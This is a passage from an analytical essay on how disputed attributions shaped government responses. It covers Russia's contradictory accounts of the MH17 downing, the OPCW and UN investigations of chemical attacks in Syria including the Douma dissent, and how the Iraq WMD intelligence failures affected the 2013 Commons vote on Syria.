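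Russia has faced no announced penalty for the illnesses. In *Sen. Warner on Anomalous Health Incidents (AHI) Update* (2025), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that proof of a foreign adversary's responsibility would require "a forceful response". An accusation would therefore commit the government to further action, so it needs stronger proof before making one.

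The dispute was especially damaging inside the CIA. iefimerida's *«Σαν να με χτυπούσαν με ρόπαλο στο κεφάλι»*, a Greek summary of a Guardian article, reports that some officers accused the victims of faking symptoms for compensation and that the arguments ended friendships. Mark Polymeropoulos, a former senior CIA officer, went public after the agency initially dismissed his symptoms. Some former officials felt more betrayed by their own government than by Russia. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Sean Savett on Anomalous Health Incidents* (2025) listed reporting "freely and without stigma" among its aims. Investigators need such reporting as much as patients do, because officers who expect colleagues to call them liars may wait weeks before seeing a doctor, and by then an examination is less likely to show what happened to them.

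## The many explanations offered for the downing of MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Ukraine's army was fighting separatists supported by Russia. The plane was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, and all 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Unlike the investigators of Havana syndrome, who had almost no physical evidence, the MH17 investigators had evidence of a smoke trail, missile fragments and footage of a launcher on the road. Russian officials and media nevertheless offered a series of other explanations, several of which contradicted one another.

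### The missile and its route

The weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft system whose launcher is a tracked vehicle with its own radar. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) sets out the evidence. Separatist fighters brought the launcher from Russia during the night of 16 July. The next day, people photographed or filmed it on the same Volvo lorry in Donetsk, Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez. It then drove under its own power from Snizhne towards a farm field near Pervomaiskyi. It carried four missiles in Makiivka, but a video from Luhansk early the following morning shows one missing. In intercepted calls, separatists discussed taking a Buk to "Pervomaiske", and their phones moved between transmission masts along the launcher's route.

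Photographs from two towns show a smoke trail, and their lines of sight cross just west of Pervomaiskyi. A former separatist fighter, known only as M58, described the launch and said his comrades rejoiced, then were horrified when they realised they had hit an airliner. A crew member's body contained a piece of metal shaped like a bow tie, a shape found only in the newer type of Buk warhead. The court concluded that the launcher's crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it could not establish who had ordered the launch.

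The Joint Investigation Team (JIT), a group of investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, traced the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, as it recounts in *Reaction JIT to press conference of Russian Ministry of Defense* (2018).

### Six accounts in four years

Russia's defence ministry gave the first of its detailed accounts four days after the crash. It presented radar images that supposedly showed a Ukrainian fighter jet near the airliner, and satellite pictures of Ukrainian Buk launchers in the area. It did not directly accuse Ukraine of using either weapon.

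| Date | Source | Account | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Defence ministry | A Ukrainian jet was near the airliner, and Ukrainian Buks were in the area | Suggests two different weapons |
| November 2014 | Channel One, state television | A satellite picture shows a jet firing at the airliner | Shows a different type of jet from the one the ministry had described |
| June 2015 | Almaz-Antey, the state-owned maker of the Buk | A newer Buk missile came from near Zaroshchenske, which Russia said Ukraine held | Leaves no role for the jet |
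| October 2015 | Almaz-Antey | An older Buk missile came from the same area | Changes the missile |
| September 2016 | Defence ministry | New radar data show no missile coming from separatist territory | The data show no fighter jet either |
| September 2018 | Defence ministry | Serial numbers trace the missile to a Ukrainian unit, and videos of the launcher are fakes | Fits Almaz-Antey's second account but not its first |

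Bloggers soon showed that Channel One's picture was a montage. In 2015 Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public photographs and videos, argued that the ministry's satellite pictures had false dates and signs of editing. A German image expert criticised Bellingcat's method, but American arms control researchers reached the same conclusion a year later. The Dutch judges found that material from the Russian authorities had "repeatedly turned out to be forged" or showed clear signs of tampering.

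Investigators revise their views as evidence improves, so changing an explanation is not always dishonest. Russia's accounts did become more consistent. Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts and sorrow* (2022) describes how officials and state media first supported various theories, then insisted that the weapon was a Ukrainian Buk once the evidence pointed to a Buk. But Russia never adequately explained why a fighter jet appeared in its first set of radar data and not in its second. Even a genuine serial number would show only where the Soviet Union sent the missile in 1986, not who fired it in 2014.

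Almaz-Antey knew the Buk better than anyone, but it was under sanctions over MH17 and had an obvious interest in the result. The court was still willing to consider its calculations, but rejected them because Dutch and Belgian experts could not reproduce them. Lawyers for one defendant suggested that a Ukrainian crew had fired at an Air India airliner and hit MH17 by mistake. The judges replied that the Indian aircraft was already far out of range, and that MH17 was approaching from a direction the launcher's radar would not have covered.

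### How contradictory stories could work

*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, gave this style of propaganda its name. It describes a rapid, repetitive stream of messages on many channels, with no commitment to truth or consistency. Paul and Matthews argue that this can succeed because people tend to believe what they hear first, what they hear often and what seems to come from several sources. They also argue that contradictions damage its credibility less than one might expect, because few people see every version, and those who do may think the source has learned something new.

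The paper applies general research on persuasion to Russian propaganda and does not test whether the MH17 stories changed anyone's mind. It is mostly about how people come to believe false stories, but such stories may also work without anyone believing them, as long as people conclude that the truth can't be known.

Suppose an official gives each of three rival accounts a 10 per cent chance of being true. She thinks each is probably false, but she has only 70 per cent left for the true account. At that level of confidence, of the three hypothetical allies described earlier, with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, only the one with the 0.6 threshold would still act.

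To a careful official, a series of contradictory accounts from one government should make its guilt look more likely, because an innocent government has less reason to publish forgeries or keep changing its story. The tactic should therefore work best on people who hear the accounts separately or don't realise that they come from the same government.

When ordinary users pass a story on, they can hide where it came from. Golovchenko, Hartmann and Adler-Nissen (2018), in *State, media and civil society in the information warfare over Ukraine*, examined about 950,000 tweets to see who was spreading competing claims about the crash. They sorted accounts into state, media and civil society, which included citizens and campaign groups. Individual citizens were the most active spreaders of both disinformation and attempts to counter it. According to the researchers' summary, *Who spread disinformation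 about the MH17 crash*, most of the citizen accounts were unlikely to be bots.

Golovchenko and colleagues think this challenges the idea of an information war run by states. It is a good argument against treating citizens as a passive audience, but it doesn't show that citizens invented the stories. Someone who retweets a claim about a Ukrainian jet is still spreading the defence ministry's account. A count of tweets also doesn't measure how many readers believed the stories.

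### What people believed and what governments did

In Russia the stories seem to have produced more conviction than confusion. When the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, asked people about the crash that July, some 82 per cent blamed Ukrainian forces and 3 per cent blamed the separatists. Of all respondents, 46 per cent said Ukrainian forces had used a ground-launched missile and 36 per cent said a military aircraft. The ministry had suggested both, and the contradiction did not change whom they blamed. However, state television had been attacking Ukraine's government for months, so many of them would probably have blamed Ukraine anyway.

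In the Netherlands, a poll by Maurice de Hond found that roughly four in five people wanted economic sanctions on Russia even if they damaged the Dutch economy. The poll asked a different question from Levada's, so the two results cannot be used to compare beliefs directly. Still, the Dutch result suggests that the Russian accounts had little success in the country with the most victims.

The EU also responded despite these accounts. On 16 July, the day before the crash, its leaders had agreed to widen their sanctions because of Russia's support for the separatists. On 29 July, all 28 governments agreed to much broader sanctions, which restricted Russian state banks' access to European capital markets, banned new arms deals, and limited exports of oil technology and of goods with military uses. They mentioned the deaths on MH17, but justified the sanctions by citing Russia's wider role in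 destabilising Ukraine.

The EU thus avoided deciding who fired the missile, the question the Russian accounts had confused, much as the Lytton commission had avoided deciding who set off the charge at Mukden. Governments that disagreed about the missile could still agree that Russia should stop arming the separatists. Doubt may have made the measures milder, but economic interests explain their limits better. The measures exempted Russian gas, on which several members depended, and existing arms contracts, including a French sale of two warships.

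The UN Security Council unanimously demanded on 21 July 2014 that those responsible be held to account, but did not name them. A year later, Malaysia proposed an international tribunal. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, China, Angola and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed it. A government could abstain because it was undecided, or because it was sure of Russia's guilt but didn't want to offend it.

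Malaysia's position shows that doubt could last for years, even inside the investigation. In June 2019, when the JIT announced charges against four men, the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, called the charges politically motivated and asked for proof. Seven years later, under a different prime minister, Malaysia joined the Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), which welcomes two international findings that Russia was responsible as "major steps towards truth, justice and accountability". The statement reports those findings but makes no separate accusation.

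### Eight years to a verdict

Outside investigators were much faster than the official ones. *A Russian BUK Anti-Aircraft Missile Shot Down Malaysian Airlines Flight MH17* (2016) notes that The Interpreter, the online magazine that published it, began a running review of the evidence eight days after the crash. Bellingcat published its report on the origin of the launcher in November 2014. According to Bellingcat's *Revelations and Confirmations from the MH17 JIT Press Conference* (2016), the JIT did not announce the weapon and launch site until 28 September 2016, when it confirmed Bellingcat's main findings and added new evidence, including an unpublished photograph of the smoke trail. DW's *Investigators* (2016) reported that the Russian military had announced its new radar data two days before the JIT's announcement.

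The JIT needed longer partly because it was preparing a criminal case, which required it to authenticate images, question witnesses and investigate other explanations. It also complained that Russia had left several of its questions unanswered, including one from May 2018 about numbers on missile parts. Russia presented its own findings on the numbers at a press conference that September. Australia did not wait for a trial and has held Russia legally responsible since May 2018, according to the Australian government's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*.

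The trial began in March 2020 and lasted 32 months. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, attributes part of that time to defence requests to reinvestigate alternative explanations of the downing. The rival accounts could delay the verdict even though they did not persuade the judges. On 17 November 2022, the court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko in absentia of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant represented by lawyers.

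Some of Russia's objections to the investigation had a basis. Ukraine was both a member of the JIT and the main suspect in Russia's account, and its security service supplied much of the evidence. The judges answered that prosecutors had identified this material and checked it, and that experts from countries outside the conflict had found no trace of tampering. The judges also held that prosecutors had violated due process by putting an elaborate presentation of the evidence online during the trial, but that this had not made the trial unfair.

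Russia's foreign ministry complained that the case file left out raw Russian radar data and the results of Almaz-Antey's full-scale experiment, according to the Russian state news outlet Sputnik (2022). But the judges discussed Almaz-Antey's work at length before rejecting it. Moscow has made similar charges of bias against the inspectors who investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

Two international bodies ruled against Russia in 2025. On 12 May, the 36-member Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, voted that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. ICAO said its Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states. On 9 July, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths. According to the Dutch government's *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), the judges also found that Russia's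 continued denials and lack of cooperation had caused the victims' relatives further suffering, in breach of the ban on inhuman treatment. The Kremlin declared the judgment void.

Russia has challenged only the ICAO decision, which it appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports that Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026 and still maintains that Ukraine shot down the aircraft, citing markings on the missile fragments. In November 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia was appealing on nine grounds and that the ICAO decision was frozen, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The freeze is routine because the aviation treaty suspends such decisions during an appeal.

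Court rulings can also be used to support new claims. The Russian newspaper Kommersant writes that in 2024 the International Court of Justice rejected accusations about Russia's involvement in the downing of MH17. In that case, the court held that a treaty on financing terrorism did not cover supplies of weapons, and it did not decide who had shot down the aircraft.

### What a late judgment could still change

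The verdict came in November 2022, too late to influence the sanctions of 2014. By then the EU had imposed far heavier sanctions over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so a conviction could add little. None of those convicted went to prison in the Netherlands. A Russian court jailed Girkin in 2024, but on an extremism charge, after he had criticised how the Kremlin was fighting the war.

Compensation is still unsettled. The Dutch government has spent more than €220 million on the disaster, according to *Dutch government's MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (The Hague Insider, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights can now set damages, but Russia has left the convention that the court enforces and is unlikely to pay willingly. The ICAO Council told Russia to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands, an obligation that now depends on Russia's appeal to the International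 Court of Justice. That court cannot force Russia to pay either, but Russia would find a defeat there harder to dismiss as biased because it chose to bring the case.

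## Disputed investigations of chemical attacks in Syria

In the MH17 case, Russia mainly offered other explanations of the evidence. After chemical attacks in Syria, Russia and the allied government of Bashar al-Assad also argued that the investigators had no right to name a culprit. Better evidence can't settle a dispute over the investigators' authority.

### Ghouta and the question the UN could not answer

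Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in Ghouta, killing hundreds of people, by some counts more than 1,400. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in the city investigating earlier allegations. It spent two hours in Moadamiyah, to the west, and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, to the east. On 16 September the United Nations (2013) announced "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin rockets. But the team had no authority to investigate who had fired them, as Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) pointed out.

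Others could still draw conclusions from its data. The team found the motor of an M14, a Soviet-designed artillery rocket, in Moadamiyah. In the east it found larger rockets whose warheads could hold about 56 litres. Five such warheads would hold about 280 litres. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had built its own sarin plant, released only a few litres in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two target areas were 16 kilometres apart, according to Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013). Rebels trying to frame the government would have needed a large amount of sarin and two kinds of rocket.

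The direction of the rockets is weaker evidence than many people thought. The team could work out the direction at two impact sites. The rocket that hit Moadamiyah came from the north-east, and the one that hit Ein Tarma came from slightly north of west. Commentators extended the two lines until they crossed near a Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres away. But in January 2014 the weapons analysts Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol estimated that the larger rocket could fly only about two kilometres. If so, it was launched much nearer the front line, where it is harder to say who held the ground.

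The chemical evidence also suggested that the government was responsible, but did not prove it. One laboratory found sarin and hexamine in all 17 environmental samples from the eastern sites. Sellström later said Syria's chemists used hexamine in their sarin. But hexamine is also used in explosives, and the same laboratory found it in four samples from Moadamiyah that contained no sarin. Neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 environmental samples from Moadamiyah, which the team collected five days after the attack. Blood tests provided better evidence of sarin there, since at least 14 of 15 patients tested positive.

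Russia called the UN's report "one-sided", while the United States, Britain and France said it proved Assad's guilt, according to The Moscow Times' *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (2013). By then the dispute could hardly affect the response. The British parliament had voted against joining a strike, and two days before the report came out, Washington and Moscow had agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria accepted the deal to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Removing them was worthwhile whoever had fired the rockets, so Russia could support the plan without conceding that its ally was responsible.

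### Russia's vetoes

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, had a fact-finding mission in Syria from 2014. The mission could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators. The mechanism blamed both the Syrian government and Islamic State, as did the OPCW team that later took over its work.

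| Attack | Agent | Who was blamed | Finding | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes (2014), Sarmin and Qmenas (2015) | Chlorine | Government | Joint mechanism, August and October 2016 | Helicopters dropped the devices |
| Marea (August 2015), Umm Hawsh (2016) | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | Joint mechanism, August 2016 and October 2017 | Direction of fire; no other group had the means |
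| Khan Shaykhun (April 2017) | Sarin | Government | Joint mechanism, October 2017 | Bomb crater; sarin matched the state's stockpile |
| Ltamenah (three attacks, March 2017) | Sarin and chlorine | Government | OPCW team, April 2020 | Jets dropped sarin bombs; a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder |
| Saraqib (February 2018) | Chlorine | Government | OPCW team, April 2021 | A helicopter dropped a cylinder |
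| Douma (April 2018) | Chlorine | Government | OPCW team, January 2023 | Chemical traces, impact damage and flight records |
| Marea (September 2015) | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | OPCW team, February 2024 | Shelling from the group's territory |
| Kafr Zeita (October 2016) | Chlorine | Government | OPCW team, January 2026 | A helicopter dropped a cylinder |

Sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Laboratories matched impurities in it to a precursor from Syria's stockpile. One of these impurities, hexafluorophosphate, also appears in the UN's results for five of the Ghouta samples. The joint mechanism's case had weaknesses. Its investigators did not visit the town, and hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the time of the attack. The mechanism could not tell whether this indicated staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos. But staging would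 not explain the matching impurities unless the rebels had also obtained the government's precursor.

Russia voted to renew the mechanism in November 2016, after the mechanism's first findings against the Syrian government. On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun findings came out, Russia vetoed another renewal (11 votes in favour and 2 against), arguing that the Council should read the findings first. Russia then criticised them, partly because nobody had visited the site, and vetoed further proposals on 16 November (11 to 2) and 17 November (12 to 2). The criticism was reasonable, but the vetoes ended the inquiry instead of getting its investigators to the site.

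After the attack on Douma in April 2018, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new body, with the vote again 12 to 2 in favour. Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. On 27 June they voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria. Russia said this exceeded the organisation's legal powers. Its best argument is that the chemical weapons treaty does not explicitly mention naming culprits, although it does make the member states responsible for overseeing compliance. Even if Russia is right about the OPCW's powers, that would not show that any of the findings are wrong.

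The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. In its first report, the team traced a sarin bomb dropped on Ltamenah to a jet from Shayrat airbase, and a chlorine cylinder dropped on the town's hospital to a helicopter from Hama (Al-Bab, 2020). Syria rejected the next report as "fabricated" and referred to the "so-called" team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

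### The cylinders at Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, government forces were attacking Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. Rescuers found dozens of people dead in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building nearby, in a room with a hole in the ceiling. The rebels agreed to surrender the next morning.

OPCW inspectors reached the first building on 21 April, when Russian military police controlled the area. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission concluded that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It had also found evidence of tampering at the site, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. In January 2023 the OPCW's identification team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one helicopter had dropped both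 cylinders, killing 43 people the team could name (OPCW 2023). Fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than that of a criminal court.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the team looked for the compounds it leaves behind. Concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder contained tetrachlorophenol, which chlorine gas can produce but bleach has not been shown to produce in any published research. A third party had collected that sample the day after the attack, but the inspectors' own samples from the bedroom contained the same compound. Conifer wood from both buildings contained a pair of chemicals that only chlorine gas produces on its own, a finding that came from the Douma investigation itself. Rebels are therefore very unlikely to have faked these traces with bleach.

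The chemistry shows that chlorine gas was present, but not that the cylinders fell from the air. The team relied on the damage and flight records for that. At least five military helicopters were over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38, when witnesses say the attack took place, and the rebels had no aircraft.

### The inspectors who disagreed

An internal "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, leaked in May 2019. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. He calculated that a cylinder dropped from at least 500 metres would have gone right through the roof of the apartment building, but the one found there had not. The identification team's experts replied that he gave no reason for choosing 500 metres. They calculated that the cylinder hit the roof at about 55 metres per second, which it would reach in a fall of about 175 metres. If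 air resistance is ignored, a fall from 500 metres delivers nearly three times as much energy.

Henderson's calculation is therefore evidence only against a high drop. He had some reason to assume one, because flying at 175 metres over armed rebels is dangerous even after dark. But the team also thought the cylinder might have lost speed by hitting a wall first, in which case it could have fallen from higher up.

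Henderson also could not see how the other cylinder had passed through the ceiling with its valve intact and ended up on the bed. The hole was 166 centimetres long, and the cylinder with its metal frame and fins measured 167.5. The team estimated that the impact had shortened it to about 150 centimetres, and considered a bounce onto the bed plausible. This explanation is less satisfying than the team's answer about the roof. But placing the cylinders by hand would have meant carrying nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs in two buildings, unnoticed, during a bombardment.

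The dissenters' best argument is that the deaths do not fit chlorine poisoning. According to Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article that takes the dissenters' side, OPCW officials consulted toxicologists in Germany in June 2018, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The mission left this trip out of the timeline in its final report. Chlorine has a strong smell that usually drives people away, and it often takes hours to kill. These victims seemed to have collapsed quickly, with foam around their mouths, yet laboratories found no nerve agent. If chlorine did not kill them, they may have died somewhere else.

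The identification team answered that the dose was high enough to kill quickly. At moderate concentrations, chlorine causes fluid to build up in the lungs after three or four hours, but above 400 parts per million it kills within minutes. The team put the concentration in the building at 1,000 parts per million or more. In its models, the gas cut off escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second after a minute. People in the basement may also have climbed towards the source, because the usual advice in a gas attack was to go up. Another toxicologist, new to the case, studied 55 anonymised accounts and found them consistent with a sudden high dose.

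This is a good answer if the estimated concentration is right, and the chemical traces support it. But the team did not name its toxicologist, and Transcend says the OPCW has never explained why it left out the earlier advice. The dissenters have a better case about how the OPCW handled disagreement than about what happened in Douma.

One of the OPCW's early replies did not help, because it too focused on the investigators. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson and another former inspector had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The detailed technical answer came only three years later.

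The Assad government made the dispute harder to resolve. It never let the identification team visit Douma. It had promised in May 2018 to keep the cylinders secure, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that they had been destroyed. When the team asked Russia for evidence in 2022, Russia repeated that the investigation exceeded the OPCW's legal authority and sent none.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

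Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. The following February, Arias met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus and brought the first member of the identification team to enter Syria, according to the OPCW (2026). The team's report on Kafr Zeita in January 2026 was the first to benefit from Syrian cooperation. The team found that a chlorine cylinder had injured 35 people it could name, according to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*.

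In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW said they resembled weapons used at Ghouta in 2013 and at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Infostart's *Rejtett vegyifegyver-készletekre bukkantak Szíriában* (2026). Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that Syria's envoy reported more than 70 munitions, along with hexamine and raw ingredients for sarin. Syria's new rulers fought Assad and have reasons to want him blamed, so it matters that the OPCW's own inspectors confirmed the find.

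These finds make it harder to argue that only rebels had the rockets used at Ghouta, though neither attribution body has issued a finding on that attack. They add little about Douma, where the dispute is over how two chlorine cylinders got to where they were found. More evidence may come from Syria's documents about the old programme. By November 2026 it had given the OPCW over 100,000 pages, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In September, 19 of the 26 gaps the OPCW had identified in Syria's original declaration were still unresolved.

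### Strikes, sanctions and prosecutions

The governments that launched military strikes did not wait for the investigators, so the disputes did not prevent the strikes. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria on 14 April 2018, a week before inspectors reached the building in Douma.

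Joint penalties were more vulnerable, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions based on the mechanism's first findings. The EU imposed its own sanctions on officials and scientists and expressed "full confidence" in the investigators' impartiality, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. In April 2021, a year after the Ltamenah report, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. They restored those rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

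Prosecutors have moved much more slowly. In October 2020 the Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) and its partners filed a criminal complaint in Germany over the sarin attack on Ghouta. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023, but France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he had immunity as the serving head of state when they issued it. The judges soon issued another. Syria's new authorities have detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the weapons programme, including senior officers, but Assad remains in Russia.

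## Iraq's missing weapons and distrust of later claims

Western governments that blamed Assad for chemical attacks also had to persuade their own citizens, many of whom remembered earlier claims about Iraq's weapons. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Although those claims were about a government's weapons rather than responsibility for an attack, they came from the same intelligence agencies that help to attribute attacks.

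### How the agencies got Iraq wrong

The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, said in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 most of the agencies had judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried after 1991 to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons.

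The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's specialists in conventional weapons called them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. Analysts dismissed Iraq's own explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, as a cover story and counted it as support for their theory. But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was almost no evidence either way.

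Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defense Department officials who collected his reports did not vet him, and CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about him emerged inside the agencies after the October estimate, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove questionable material from his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council. The speech also used information from another source, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The agencies had no general rule for recalling a report once they knew it was false.

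As in the Gulf of Tonkin case, officials passed on conclusions without the doubts about them. Lord Butler, who led a British review in 2004, found that a government dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence. RFE/RL (2004) quoted him as saying that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, and that it should not have included the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that he also criticised the Secret Intelligence Service for failing to check its human sources properly. According to the Acronym Institute, Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians. The Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

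The American commission found no political pressure on analysts either, but a quotation in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* shows that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the analysts' work. By April 2005, half of Americans polled by Gallup said the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons. Agencies can correct faulty methods, but doing so is unlikely to reassure people who think the government lied.

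### The intelligence case against Assad

On 29 August 2013, eight days after the sarin attack on Ghouta, the House of Commons debated whether Britain might join American strikes on Syria. The British government published a letter, *Syria* (2013), from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees the British agencies' joint assessments. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible and found "no plausible alternative scenarios". It had high confidence in all its judgments except the one about motive. It relied on 14 earlier chemical attacks that it attributed to the Syrian government, the rebels' inability to mount an attack on this scale, and a "limited but growing" body of intelligence.

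This openness about the limits of the evidence was partly a result of Iraq. According to testimony in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Chilcot report, each committee assessment since Butler's review has had a box on its front page setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. The prime minister, David Cameron, also told members of parliament (MPs) that there was no "100% certainty" about who was responsible, and pointed to evidence they could see for themselves, including at least 95 videos, according to Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013).

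Restoring the caveats made the case more honest but also easier for his opponents to reject. The Labour MP John McDonnell quoted "highly likely" and "some evidence" and said they were not good enough. Others pointed to the missing motive, and George Galloway asked whether the Syrian government was "mad enough" to do it.

MPs who distrusted the agencies also had reason to discount the committee's best arguments, because they could not check for themselves who had carried out the 14 earlier attacks or what weapons the rebels had. The videos of the victims did not show who had fired the rockets.

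Cameron's motion required a report from the UN inspectors, an effort to win Security Council backing and a second Commons vote before Britain could join any strikes. Labour proposed similar steps and added a demand for "compelling evidence" of the Syrian government's responsibility. MPs rejected Labour's version by 332 votes to 220 and Cameron's by 285 to 272, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Most of them had therefore voted for a text that kept force possible, even though both texts failed. That night Cameron ruled out British participation.

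### How much of the defeat was due to Iraq

Speakers, including supporters of the motion, mentioned the Iraq War 100 times, according to the Remote Warfare Programme's *Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (2018). Cameron said that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and his deputy, Nick Clegg, warned that it would be a second tragedy if the memory of Iraq stopped Britain from upholding international law. But Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*, find that most MPs who raised Iraq used it as a warning, and that these MPs came from all parties. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary during the invasion, said the intelligence failure had raised "the bar that we have to get over" before military action.

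In *UK intervention in Syria*, Strong reports that MPs who mentioned Iraq were more likely than average to vote against Cameron. This does not show that Iraq changed their votes, because MPs who had already decided to oppose him might have used Iraq as a convenient argument. Only 61 MPs spoke, and most MPs who voted followed their party.

Party politics alone could easily have decided the result. Kaarbo and Kenealy count 30 Conservative rebels and ten from the Liberal Democrats, Cameron's coalition partners, while BBC News' *Syria vote* lists 39 in all. Many of the Conservative rebels already disliked Cameron's leadership. Labour had withdrawn its expected support shortly before the debate, and party managers began courting doubters too late. Cameron would have won if seven rebels had voted with him.

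War-weariness is harder to separate from distrust, because both came partly from Iraq. *Interpreting the Syria vote* (Strong, 2015) cites a poll in which only 22 per cent of the public favoured intervention, but we cannot tell from it how many doubted Assad's guilt. Many MPs thought that limited strikes would achieve nothing or would draw Britain into the civil war. In the earlier formula, distrust of the agencies can lead an MP to vote against action by lowering their estimate of the suspect's guilt, and fear of another long war can do so by raising their threshold for acting.

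In September 2014 the Commons approved air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, with 57 per cent of the public in favour. MPs did not need secret intelligence to know who was responsible, because the group had published videos of its members killing hostages. If war-weariness alone explained the opposition in 2013, a return to Iraq should have been especially unpopular, so the result suggests that distrust of intelligence mattered in 2013. The comparison is rough, because in 2014 Labour supported the government and Iraq had asked for help. An experiment that gave people the same accusation with and without a reminder of Iraq would separate these effects better.

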